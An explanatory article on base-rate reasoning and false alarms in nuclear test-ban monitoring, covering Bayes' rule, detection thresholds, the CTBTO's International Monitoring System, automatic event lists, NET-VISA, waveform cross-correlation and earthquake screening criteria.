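# Base rates and false alarms in arms control monitoring, from the nuclear test ban to AI enforcement

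## Why an accurate detector can be wrong about most of what it flags

Arms control monitors check, usually from a distance, whether states keep to a treaty that limits their weapons. They mostly see indirect signs of a possible violation, such as a tremor, a trace of gas or a shape on a satellite image, and the cause is nearly always innocent. How likely an alarm is to indicate a violation therefore depends on both the instrument's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of examined events that are violations.

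Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 events, nearly all of them earthquakes and mine blasts, and one is a forbidden nuclear test. The detector flags 99% of violations and 1% of innocent events, so it will almost certainly flag the test, along with about 1,000 of the 99,999 innocent events. Only one of the roughly 1,001 flagged events is then a violation, so the probability that a flagged event is a violation is about 0.1%.

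The detector is working as specified. Its detection probability, the probability that it flags a real violation, is 99%. Its false alarm rate, the probability that it flags an innocent event, is 1%. The 0.1% figure is the posterior probability, which is how likely a violation is once the monitor has combined the base rate with the evidence. The monitor can't get it from the detector's specifications alone, because it also depends on how common violations are among the events being monitored.

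The list is still useful. Before the detector ran, each event had one chance in 100,000 of being the test. An event on the list now has about one chance in 1,000, and an event left off it has about one in ten million. Analysts can examine 1,001 events closely, which they could never do with 100,000. But an event's presence on the list is far from proof that it was the test.

### Bayes' rule and its odds form

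Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. In its usual form it divides the violations that the detector flags by everything that it flags:

P(violation | flag) = P(violation) × P(flag | violation) ÷ [P(violation) × P(flag | violation) + P(innocent) × P(flag | innocent)]

The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers above, the top of the fraction is 0.00001 × 0.99 and the bottom is that product plus 0.99999 × 0.01, so the fraction equals 0.00099, or about 0.1%.

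The odds form is easier to use by hand. Odds set the chances for something against the chances against it, so one violation among 100,000 events means prior odds of 1 to 99,999. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is a violation than if it is innocent. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the detector in the example, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. The posterior odds are 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,010. That is a probability of about 1 in 1,011, the same 0.1% as before.

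For a flag to make guilt as likely as innocence, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99,999. With detection still at 99%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. Raising the detection probability hardly helps, because a detector that never missed anything would have a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 99. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold raises the ratio to 990 and the posterior probability of guilt to about 1%.

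The mathematician Thomas Hair applied the same base rate to the search for alien signals in *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012). He imagined a million bursts of radio noise from space, ten of them made by an alien civilisation, and an algorithm that misclassifies one in a thousand bursts of either kind. It would flag the ten artificial bursts and about 1,000 natural ones, so about 1% of the flagged bursts would be artificial. If the algorithm misclassified only one in a million, that share would rise to about 91% (Hair prints 92%, a small error).

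The prior odds in the rule are much less certain than the likelihood ratio. Engineers can estimate a likelihood ratio from past earthquakes and explosions, but the prior odds of a secret treaty violation depend partly on violations that nobody found and partly on what one thinks of the government in question. Two analysts can therefore agree entirely about the instrument, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach different conclusions. With the detector above, an analyst who starts from a base rate of one in 1,000 arrives at 9%, while a colleague who starts from one in 100,000 arrives at 0.1%.

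### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Each row of the table covers 100,000 events and assumes the same detector, with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Only the base rate differs between rows.

| Base rate | Violations | Violations flagged | Innocent events flagged | Probability that a flagged event is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
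| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A manufacturer could truthfully call this device "99% accurate" in every row. Most people take that to mean that an alarm is right 99 times in 100, which is true only when violations are as common as innocent events.

Accuracy, meaning the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. A device that never flags anything would be useless, but it would be right about 99,999 of the 100,000 events in the last row. That is an accuracy of 99.999%, well above the detector's.

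The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this kind of comparison for the tests that clinicians used to sort patients, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test was efficient only if it allowed more correct decisions than the base rates alone would give, and they complained that published work "virtually never" reported base rates. They had also noticed colleagues confusing the probability that a patient with a given diagnosis shows a test sign with the probability that a patient who shows the sign has the diagnosis. This confusion is the base-rate fallacy. A later experiment, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, found it even in people who had supplied the base rates themselves and were trying to be accurate, so a lack of information cannot fully explain it.

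The treaty detector fails Meehl and Rosen's standard because it makes about 1,000 errors where the silent box makes one. The standard seems too harsh for a first screening, since it counts every error equally, and a false alarm that an analyst clears up in an hour matters much less than a missed nuclear test. It is a fair standard for a detector whose flag leads straight to a penalty.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed a small installation that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries, for a base rate of two in 100,000. If the software detects every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, only 67% of its alarms are real. If the detection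 probability falls to 70%, 58% are still real. But if the software detects every intrusion and the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only 2% are real. The inputs are guesses, as Axelsson acknowledged, but his conclusion that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system holds for almost any inputs that keep intrusions rare.

Axelsson also thought operators would lose faith in a detector long before half its alarms were false. The exact tolerance is uncertain, because he had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. He also repeated older advice to intruders to try an alarmed door during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

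In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Robert Erbacher of the US Army Research Laboratory applied a false positive rate of 0.37%, close to the best in the literature, to a real organisation's incoming traffic of 2.5 terabytes a day. The result was about 440,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

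Erbacher also found that researchers do not agree on what "false alarm rate" means. For the treaty detector, the probability that an innocent event sets off a flag is 1%, while the share of flags that are false is 99.9%. Published papers use the term for both quantities, and some use it for the share of real attacks missed. Axelsson defines it in the first sense but at one point uses the second, writing of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms. Comparing two systems' false alarm rates is therefore valid only if both were calculated with the same formula.

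### Moving the threshold

The detector described so far gives only a yes or no. Most real instruments produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which an event counts as suspicious.

Innocent events and violations produce overlapping scores, so no threshold avoids both false alarms and missed violations. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain this with the eye disease glaucoma, which raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified figures, a pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye and a pressure above 40 always means disease, but anything in between can occur in either. A doctor who sets the threshold at 10 finds virtually every case but alarms a great many healthy people. Raising the threshold to 35 alarms very few healthy people but misses more than half of the sick ones.

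*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) gives illustrative numbers for the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms in breast X-rays. If radiologists act when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act at 2%, they catch 95% and wrongly alarm 50%. The lower threshold could be worthwhile in a population where half the women had cancer. But if the same rates applied to 100,000 seismic events, only one of them a nuclear test, lowering the threshold would raise the chance of detecting the test from 80% to 95% and add about 30,000 false alarms. Each flag would also be weaker evidence of a test, because the likelihood ratio falls from 4 (0.80 ÷ 0.20) to 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50).

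Analysts plot this trade-off as a curve, with the detection probability on one axis, the false alarm rate on the other and one point for every possible threshold. Engineers first drew such curves to judge how well radar sets in the Second World War told enemy aircraft from noise, which is why the plot is called a "receiver operating characteristic", or ROC, curve. Changing the threshold moves the system to a different point on the same curve, and only better evidence can shift the curve itself. A politician who asks a monitoring agency for both fewer misses and fewer false alarms is therefore asking for new instruments or new methods.

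The right threshold depends on both the base rate and the harm each kind of error does. Swets and colleagues give the example of cracks in aircraft wings. A missed crack can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm only takes an aircraft out of service, which is a reason for a lenient threshold. But cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold would ground an unworkable number of aircraft, which is a reason for a strict one. A nuclear test ban poses a somewhat similar problem, because violations are very rare and missing one may do great harm.

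### The test ban and its monitoring network

Article I of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids parties to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022). Earlier agreements were narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) recounts that a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and that a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Because the CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, monitors have reason to care about very small events.

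The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because not all of the 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, builds and runs the verification system. By the summer of 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and Tonga had become the 179th to ratify it, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that the treaty had still not taken effect that September, thirty years after the first signatures.

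The main part of that machinery is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It uses four kinds of sensor. The certified totals below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Technology | What the stations record | Stations planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves through the ground | 170 | 155 |
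| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the atmosphere too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the planned stations, radioactive noble gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect releases of energy and help locate them, but earthquakes and quarry blasts release energy too. Radionuclide stations detect debris from a nuclear explosion, which is much stronger evidence, but little of it may escape from an explosion deep underground. The CTBTO says the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

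Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They usually take the base-10 logarithm of the ground movement divided by the wave's period, then add a correction for distance and depth. At the same distance, an event one unit higher in magnitude produces waves ten times as large, and an event 0.3 of a unit higher produces waves about twice as large. Seismologists write mb for a magnitude measured from body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and Ms for one measured from surface waves. Because both are logarithms, subtracting one from the other compares the two kinds of wave as a ratio. Explosions tend to produce stronger body waves relative to their surface waves than earthquakes do.

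The base rate also depends on magnitude. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes are ten times as common for each unit down the magnitude scale. A network that lowers its detection threshold by one unit therefore records roughly ten times as many earthquakes, and violations will make up a smaller share of what it records unless it also picks up about ten times as many secret tests.

The data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the sequence for the seismic and acoustic stations. Computers search each station's record for signals, then group signals from different stations that seem to share a source. Human analysts review the resulting list, remove events that are not real and correct the rest. A final automatic step, screening, removes events that look natural. Every event that the screening criteria cannot clearly classify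 stays on the list, so an event's presence there does not identify it as an explosion. More than 100 earthquakes occur on a typical day, so the 100,000 events in the worked count would take less than three years to accumulate.

The IDC does not make that identification either. The treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. A state can have the centre apply the state's own screening criteria, and can add data from its own satellites and seismometers. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes monitoring, which is a technical capability, from verification, which is a judgement about whether that capability is good enough for a country's security. Governments with the same data can differ on that judgement.

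A government that suspects a violation can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. The treaty's Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and approval needs at least 30 votes. The treaty therefore sets a low threshold for keeping an event on a list and a much higher one for sending inspectors to a state. The higher threshold cannot be applied yet, because there will be no Executive Council until the treaty enters into force. Governments already receive the data, and each decides for itself what an event was.

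## Events that never happened: the monitoring network's automatic lists

Before a government can judge what an event was, the IDC has to establish that there was an event. Its computers draft a list of events, and analysts reject more than half of the entries. The rejected entries are false events, most of which the software assembled from unrelated signals. They aren't yet false alarms, because nobody has suspected a violation, but they take up analysts' time. Any rule strict enough to remove most of them will also remove some real events, one of which could be a nuclear test.

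### From ground noise to a detection

Wind, traffic and ocean waves keep the ground moving all the time, so the IDC's software looks for sudden rises above the recent noise level. At each station, it keeps a running short-term average of the signal over about the last second and a running long-term average over a much longer period. It then divides the short-term average by the long-term one. In steady noise, the ratio stays near 1. When a seismic wave arrives, the short-term average jumps while the long-term average barely moves, and the software declares a detection if the ratio passes a set threshold.

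In one CTBTO experiment, Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, applied this test to a processed version of the station records. They used windows of 0.8 and 20 seconds and ignored any ratio below 2.5. If noise averages 100 units over the 20-second window, the level in the 0.8-second window has to reach 250. A station on noisy ground therefore misses weak waves that a quiet station would detect.

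The software does not identify what caused the rise. For each detection it stores the time, the size of the signal and the direction it came from. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. At these stations the software also measures how fast the wave crossed the array, which gives a rough idea of how far away the source was.

### Joining detections into an event

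Seismologists know fairly well how long a wave takes to travel from any point on Earth to any station. The software can therefore propose an event at some place and test it by subtracting the travel time to each station from the arrival time there. Suppose three stations lie 6, 8 and 11 minutes' travel from a point in the Pacific, and they record waves at 10:06:01, 10:08:00 and 10:10:58. All three arrival times imply that something happened at that point within a few seconds of 10:00. If the directions and signal sizes also fit, the software puts an event on the list.

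An event typically needs detections from at least three stations because one detection contains so little information (Moore and Russell, 2017, *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*). The IDC has a stricter rule for its final bulletin, which requires at least three primary stations, those that send data continuously. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021), this rule comes from long experience of how often the software joins the wrong detections together.

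Three is not many, given how much the stations record. *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline* (Gauthier, 2009), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, covers 26 days of IDC data from October 2002. In that time the stations produced 264,676 detections, or one every eight or nine seconds. A wave can take tens of minutes to cross the Earth, so waves from several events are usually travelling at once.

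A rough calculation shows how easily coincidences arise. If those detections were spread evenly and at random over the 48 stations that contributed to the lists, each station would have one about every seven minutes. For a supposed event at any given place and time, the chance that a given station has an unrelated detection inside an eight-second window around the predicted arrival is about 2%, and the chance that three or more of the 48 do is about 7%. The checks on direction and signal size remove most such coincidences, but some get through because the software tests places all over the globe, at all hours.

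The layout of the stations can also lead to false events. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes an event that an experimental program listed as an aftershock of the earthquake under study. The detections actually came from a magnitude 4.4 event about 2,000 km away. The only three stations involved were close together in Norway and Finland, on one line with both the earthquake and the true source, so waves from either place would have reached them from nearly the same direction. A fourth station off to one side would probably have exposed the error.

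### From the automatic lists to the reviewed bulletin

The IDC issues three automatic lists, each called a Standard Event List. The first, SEL1, appears within an hour and uses the primary seismic and the hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests data from auxiliary seismic stations near the events it has found, and SEL2 follows within four hours and SEL3 within six. Analysts review every event on SEL3. They delete false events, separate signals from two events that the software merged, reunite signals from one event that it split, and look for events it missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, or REB.

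Gauthier's counts show how much changes along the way.

| Stage, October 2002 | Count |
|---|---|
| Detections at the stations | 264,676 |
| Detections that the software joined into SEL3 events | 27,779 |
| Events on SEL3 | 3,758 |
| SEL3 events that analysts rejected | 2,052 (55%) |
| SEL3 events that analysts accepted | 1,706 (45%) |
| Events that analysts added | 240 |
| Events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin | 1,946 |

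The software listed 2,052 false events and missed 240 real ones. Of the false events, 1,768 contained no detection that the analysts used anywhere in the final bulletin. The other 284 contained pieces of real events that the software had put together wrongly. On a map, the accepted events followed the edges of the tectonic plates, as earthquakes do, while the false ones were scattered more randomly, with some clusters near the large arrays.

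Gauthier also devised a rule for telling good events from false ones, using features such as the number of stations and the strength of the signals, and reported that it worked perfectly. That result deserves little weight because he tested the rule on the same month of data he had used to derive it.

A rejected event may still have happened. Analysts delete an event from the REB if they cannot find three primary stations that detected it, even when they think it was probably real. Kitov and colleagues report that analysts save a few such events every day in a separate, more inclusive list, the Late Event Bulletin. Many were detected by only two stations, and in some regions, including the area around North Korea, the events come from mining. The share of automatic events that count as false therefore depends partly on which bulletin is used as the standard.

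### Stations that should have recorded the event

In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) used a far larger data set of 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023. They checked these against the analysts' list, the Late Event Bulletin. An event counted as real if the bulletin had a single matching event within 5 degrees (about 550 km) and 60 seconds, with detections in common at two or more stations. 41.63% of the events met this test, which makes about 244,500 real events and 342,900 false ones. The figure isn't strictly comparable with Gauthier's 45%, which is based on a later automatic list and a narrower bulletin, but false events are the majority in both.

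The team, from Tel Aviv University and Israel's national data centre, wanted to automate a check that analysts make by looking at the stations that recorded nothing. The program that joins detections uses only the stations that recorded something. If a proposed earthquake in Iran appears in the records of stations in Australia and Canada, but a sensitive array in Turkey recorded nothing, the earthquake probably did not happen.

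Cohen and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For each proposed event they took the best estimate of its place, depth, time and magnitude, and worked out how probable the stations' records would be if the event were real:

P(records | real event) = [product of π over detecting stations] × [product of (1 − π) over silent stations] × [product of g over detecting stations]

Here π is the probability that a station would detect an event of that size at that distance and depth, and g measures how well the arrival time and signal strength at a detecting station match physical predictions. The calculation leaves out stations that were switched off. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each part gives a separate score. A station that did not detect the event contributes ln 0.1, or −2.3, if it had a 90% chance of doing so, which is strong evidence against the event, but only ln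 0.95, or −0.05, if it had a 5% chance, which is almost no evidence.

They then fed these scores, along with the event's magnitude, its depth and the number of stations involved, into a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs each input and returns a probability that the event is real. For comparison, they trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are much harder to inspect. They trained all the models on events before November 2022 and tested them on the 61,658 events of the following year. The table gives the share of false events that each model rejected when its threshold was set to keep 95% of the real ones.

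| Model | What it used | False events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Magnitude, depth and station counts | 30.2% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus fit of arrival times and signal strengths | 34.6% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus the scores for detecting and silent stations | 59.2% |
| Random forest | Raw pattern of which stations were active and which detected the event | 64.2% |
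| Random forest | Raw pattern plus all of the above | 71.7% |

Arrival times help surprisingly little in telling real events from false ones. The software lists an event only if its arrival times agree, so a false event on the list passes that test almost as well as a real one. Most of the improvement comes from new evidence, the pattern of which stations detected a signal and which did not.

If the test year had the same share of real events as the whole period, it contained about 25,670 real events and 35,990 false ones. The interpretable model, the third in the table, would reject about 21,300 of the false events, sparing analysts about 58 a day, and keep 14,700. It would also reject about 1,280 real events, or between three and four a day. The share of real events on the list would rise from 42% to 62%. With the same loss of real events, the best random forest would keep only about 10,200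 false ones, and 71% of its list would be real.

The interpretable model gets good results from weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is only 2.3 (0.95 ÷ 0.408), compared with 99 for the imaginary treaty detector, but its list is still mostly correct because real events are common at this stage. The only question here is whether something happened, and for two events in five it did.

Losing 1,280 real events may not be acceptable. Nearly all would be earthquakes or mine blasts that no government cares about, but a state that wanted to hide a test would try to make it look like an event the filter discards. Ranking the events, so that analysts start with the most credible and still reach the rest, seems safer than deleting them.

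Cohen and colleagues kept location out of the final decision for the same reason. Location would almost certainly help, since real events, unlike false ones, cluster along plate boundaries. But a model that learned this pattern would rate events in places without earthquakes as less likely to be real, and a state could choose such a place for a secret test. Their model uses location only to calculate which stations should have detected the event, so an unusual site counts neither for nor against it.

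### NET-VISA's Bayesian alternative

A filter of this kind corrects the list after the software has produced it. NET-VISA, a program that computer scientists began developing for the IDC in 2009, instead builds the list using a probabilistic model of how events and noise produce detections. The model includes how often events of each size occur and where, how likely each station is to detect them, how large the timing errors usually are, and how often a station produces a detection from noise alone. The program then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections together.

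NET-VISA proposes an event, adjusts its position and time, and reassigns detections to it or away from it. It compares the probability that the event happened and caused those detections with the probability that there was no event and the detections are noise or the trailing echoes of earlier waves. If the second is higher, NET-VISA drops the event. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, applied thousands of times. From the start, NET-VISA also counts it as evidence when a station detects nothing.

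Unlike the Israeli filter, NET-VISA uses location as evidence. Its prior probabilities come partly from a map of past earthquakes, so an event in a quiet region needs stronger evidence than the same event would in Japan. The designers knew that a nuclear test might take place where no earthquake ever had, so, as Moore and Russell describe, they blended the map with a uniform layer that gives every point on Earth some probability. This reduces the disadvantage for quiet regions but does not eliminate it.

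Moore and Russell report that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the existing program. If that held for October 2002, analysts would have had to add about 96 events by hand instead of 240. The figure dates from 2017 or earlier, and Russell was one of NET-VISA's creators. Early tests at the CTBTO found a reduction of about 40%.

The CTBTO has nevertheless adopted NET-VISA slowly. Analysts have used its events to supplement the standard list since 2018. In June 2023, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) was still presenting results from tests of a version meant for full operation. One worry was that an error in training could disrupt the daily work, because the program retrained itself every week on recent data.

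*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) described the remedy, which was to train NET-VISA on about ten years of data and leave it fixed for a year or longer. On events from 13 May to 8 July, its agreement with the analysts' list rose only from 0.770 to 0.780, so the main benefit is stability. The paper also introduced an error measure in which one missed event counts about as much as ten false ones, a trade-off that monitoring bodies rarely quantify.

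In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved this version to replace the older program's list as the draft that analysts start from, according to the CTBTO's report for that year. Analysts still review the draft.

NET-VISA is trained and tested on the assumption that the analysts' bulletin is correct. If NET-VISA finds a real event that the analysts overlooked, it is scored as a mistake.

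### Waveform cross-correlation and the price of sensitivity

Analysts do overlook real events, sometimes in large numbers. The best evidence comes from waveform cross-correlation, a technique that looks for repetitions of a known signal. Two events close together send their waves through the same rock, so their records at a given station look alike. A seismologist takes the record of one clear event as a template, slides it along months of data from the same station, and at each step calculates how closely the two match:

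CC = Σ(template × record) ÷ √(Σtemplate² × Σrecord²)

The sums run over every sample in the window, which lasts a few seconds. A coefficient of 1 means identical shapes and 0 means no resemblance. At an array, the seismologist averages the coefficient over all the sensors. Noise differs between sensors and mostly cancels out, so even a coefficient of about 0.2 can reveal a signal too weak to see.

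Bobrov and colleagues tried this on the aftershocks of an Ms 8.2 earthquake off Sumatra on 11 April 2012. The REB listed 1,181 aftershocks over 44 days. Using 16 of them as templates at seven arrays, the team's program produced 4,924 candidate events, of which 2,763 had no counterpart in the REB. IDC analysts did not have time to check them all, so they reviewed every candidate from a first pass with one template and, separately, a random sample of 250 of the unmatched events.

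| Result of the review | One template | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 109 | 250 |
| Belonged to events already in the bulletin | 17 | 92 |
| Real and missing from the bulletin | 38 | 70 |
| Bogus | 54 | 88 |
| Bogus share of the new candidates | 59% | 56% |

Nearly 60% of the new candidates were false. The rest were real, and the team extrapolated from the two samples to estimate that the bulletin had missed between 600 and 750 aftershocks, more than half the number it listed. Not all of the missed aftershocks were tiny, and one of magnitude 4.95 struck 13 minutes after the main earthquake, when signals were arriving faster than the software could sort them. Bobrov and colleagues warned that a state could use such a gap to hide an explosion, though a great earthquake would have to occur when the state was ready to test.

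"Bogus" here means only that an analyst rejected the candidate event. IDC rules require the analyst to see each signal, but cross-correlation can detect signals that no analyst could see, so some of the rejected candidates were probably real. Nobody can say how many, which is a problem for a bulletin that governments are supposed to trust.

A stricter threshold could have dropped any candidate whose coefficients added up to less than 1.2 across all stations. This would have eliminated 99 of the 145 bogus events (68%) in the reviewed material, but also 34 of the 119 real ones (29%). The share of real events on the list would have risen from 45% to 65%. Losing 29% of the real events looks like a big loss for a test ban, though the team did not regard it as one. The Israeli filter removed nearly as large a share of false events and lost 5% of the real ones, although it was working on easier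 material.

Success rates in such trials also depend heavily on which candidates the analyst checks. In the 2011 trial that produced the misplaced aftershock, the program proposed 71 candidates. An analyst checked 40, starting with those that had the most stations, and confirmed 37, or 93%. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* therefore cannot show that the method is far more reliable than it appeared in the Sumatra trial, where one of the two samples was random.

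Which error is more acceptable also depends on the question. Kitov and colleagues searched old records for small shocks near North Korea's test site, using two arrays and templates from known aftershocks. In ordinary monitoring they treat even one missed event as very serious, but in this search they were more concerned about false events. Missing a small aftershock after a test mattered little, whereas a false event before the tests would have suggested natural earthquakes, or something else that needed explaining, at a site where nobody had recorded any. They therefore set strict criteria and accepted that they would miss some real aftershocks.

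Cross-correlation has not replaced the IDC's normal processing. The CTBTO is building it into software for expert technical analysis, a service the treaty's protocol provides for, and seismologists have used it on individual cases, including the event of June 2020 near China's Lop Nor test site. In continuing research on fuller catalogues, *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events* (2026) applied the method to the period before the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025. The paper treated its new events as credible only to the extent that the method also recovered almost all the events analysts had already confirmed in the same area.

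That check works only where there are confirmed events, because the technique needs one as a template. If a state tests at a new site, far from any recorded earthquake or explosion, there is no template to match. Moore and Russell gave this as a reason why monitoring agencies had been slow to adopt the technique. For a first test at an unknown place, the IDC still needs at least three stations to detect the waves independently and an analyst to accept the detections as real.

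## Screening earthquakes from possible explosions

About 100 events a day pass analysts' review and enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and almost all are earthquakes. Automatic screening is then meant to set aside the events that cannot have been nuclear tests.

The treaty's protocol, as published by the CTBTO, limits this step to events "considered to be consistent with natural phenomena or non-nuclear, man-made phenomena". It also requires the bulletin to include a score for how well each event meets the criteria, so a government can see whether an event failed narrowly or by a wide margin. The criteria are still provisional because the conference of member states must approve them at its first session, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

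*Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms|mb Seismic Event Screening* (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure as a statistical test that starts from the assumption that an event has the characteristics of an explosion. The software rejects this assumption only if the measurements strongly contradict it. The test starts there because discarding an explosion is a much more serious error than keeping an earthquake on the list of possible explosions.

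### Four categories

The software scores each event on several tests. A score above zero means the event does not look like an explosion on that test. The categories below and their average shares come from Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, which covers 25 years of the IDC's bulletins.

| Category | Condition | Share of events, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
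| Not considered | Magnitude below mb 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | mb 3.5 or more, but no test gave a score | 19% |
| Not screened out | At least one score, none above zero | 14% |
| Screened out | At least one score above zero | 32% |

The screened bulletin leaves out only the last group. The other 68% stay in it, most of which the software either did not test or had too little data to test.

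One positive score is enough to remove an event, even if it looks like an explosion on every other test. The IDC needs a rule like this because each test works only for some earthquakes. But every added test is another chance to discard a real explosion. If three independent tests each had a 2.5% chance of doing so, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.975³, or 7.3%. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012) gives the standard correction, which is to run each of k tests at a level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), where α is the acceptable overall risk. To keep the total at 2.5% with three tests, each would have to run at 0.84%.

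### Depth

Many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can bury a bomb, so the depth test screens out an event if there is 97.5% confidence that its source is more than 10 km down.

Depth is hard to measure from far away. Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explain that an error in the estimated depth can be offset by an error in the estimated starting time, because a deep event produces much the same signal at distant stations as a shallower one that began slightly earlier. Seismologists solve this problem by using depth phases, which are waves that travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and then follow the direct wave to the station. The delay between the two waves increases with the depth of the source.

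An analyst can mistake another signal for a depth phase. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos, in *Use of Depth Phases in Event Screening*, describe a 1997 earthquake near Vanuatu that the prototype data centre put at 82 km, based on eight depth phases whose arrivals the analyst had marked too late. Another catalogue put it at 42 km. The mistake was harmless because both depths rule out an explosion, but the same 40 km error could make an explosion near the surface appear to be well below the 10 km limit.

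The rules that Jepsen and Spiliopoulos tested were strict for this reason. They required at least three depth phases, each at least twice as strong as the noise, with a delay long enough to imply a depth of about 50 km. The delay also had to grow by at least 1.5 seconds between near and far stations. This last condition guards against a state setting off two explosions a few seconds apart so that the second looks like a reflection of the first, because the delay would then be the same at every station. Of 661 events with depth phases in the second half of 1999, only 128 passed. For events without depth phases, the software used the ordinary depth estimate with an extra 20 km allowance for error.

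Bowers and Selby put the share of reviewed events that the depth test removed at about 15%.

### Body waves against surface waves

The mb:Ms test works because explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards from a small volume in a fraction of a second, which produces mainly short waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and puts a larger share of its energy into long waves. Seismologists measure mb from waves with a period of about one second and Ms from waves with a period of about 20 seconds.

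The current rule, as Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote it from the IDC's manual, removes an event if

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

Here σ is the uncertainty of the magnitude difference. Adding 1.96σ makes the event look more like an explosion than it does from the measured difference alone, so events with poor data are more likely to be kept. The IDC removes an event only if the measured difference is below 0.44 when σ is 0.1, or below 0.05 when σ is 0.3. With a σ of 0.3, it will remove hardly any events.

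Alvizuri and colleagues applied the rule to three events at mines, which ended up in three different categories.

| Event | mb | Ms | mb − Ms | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiruna iron mine, Sweden, May 2020 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | Not screened out |
| Limestone mine, Tennessee, August 2021 | 4.0 | None | – | Insufficient data |
| Apatite mine, Kola Peninsula, Russia, March 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Screened out |

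For Kiruna, the difference is 4.7 − 3.0 = 1.7, far above 0.64 even before adding the uncertainty. Its surface waves would have had to reach at least Ms 4.06, more than ten times their measured size, for the software to remove it. The Russian event had a difference of 0.4, which left 0.24 for the uncertainty term, so the IDC could remove it if σ was below 0.12.

The Kiruna figure is uncertain because the same presentation also gives the event an Ms of 3.9, measured at 71 stations, which would reduce the difference from 1.7 to 0.8. The event stays on the list either way, but at 0.8 it is close to the limit, while at 1.7 it looks more like an explosion than North Korea's tests did.

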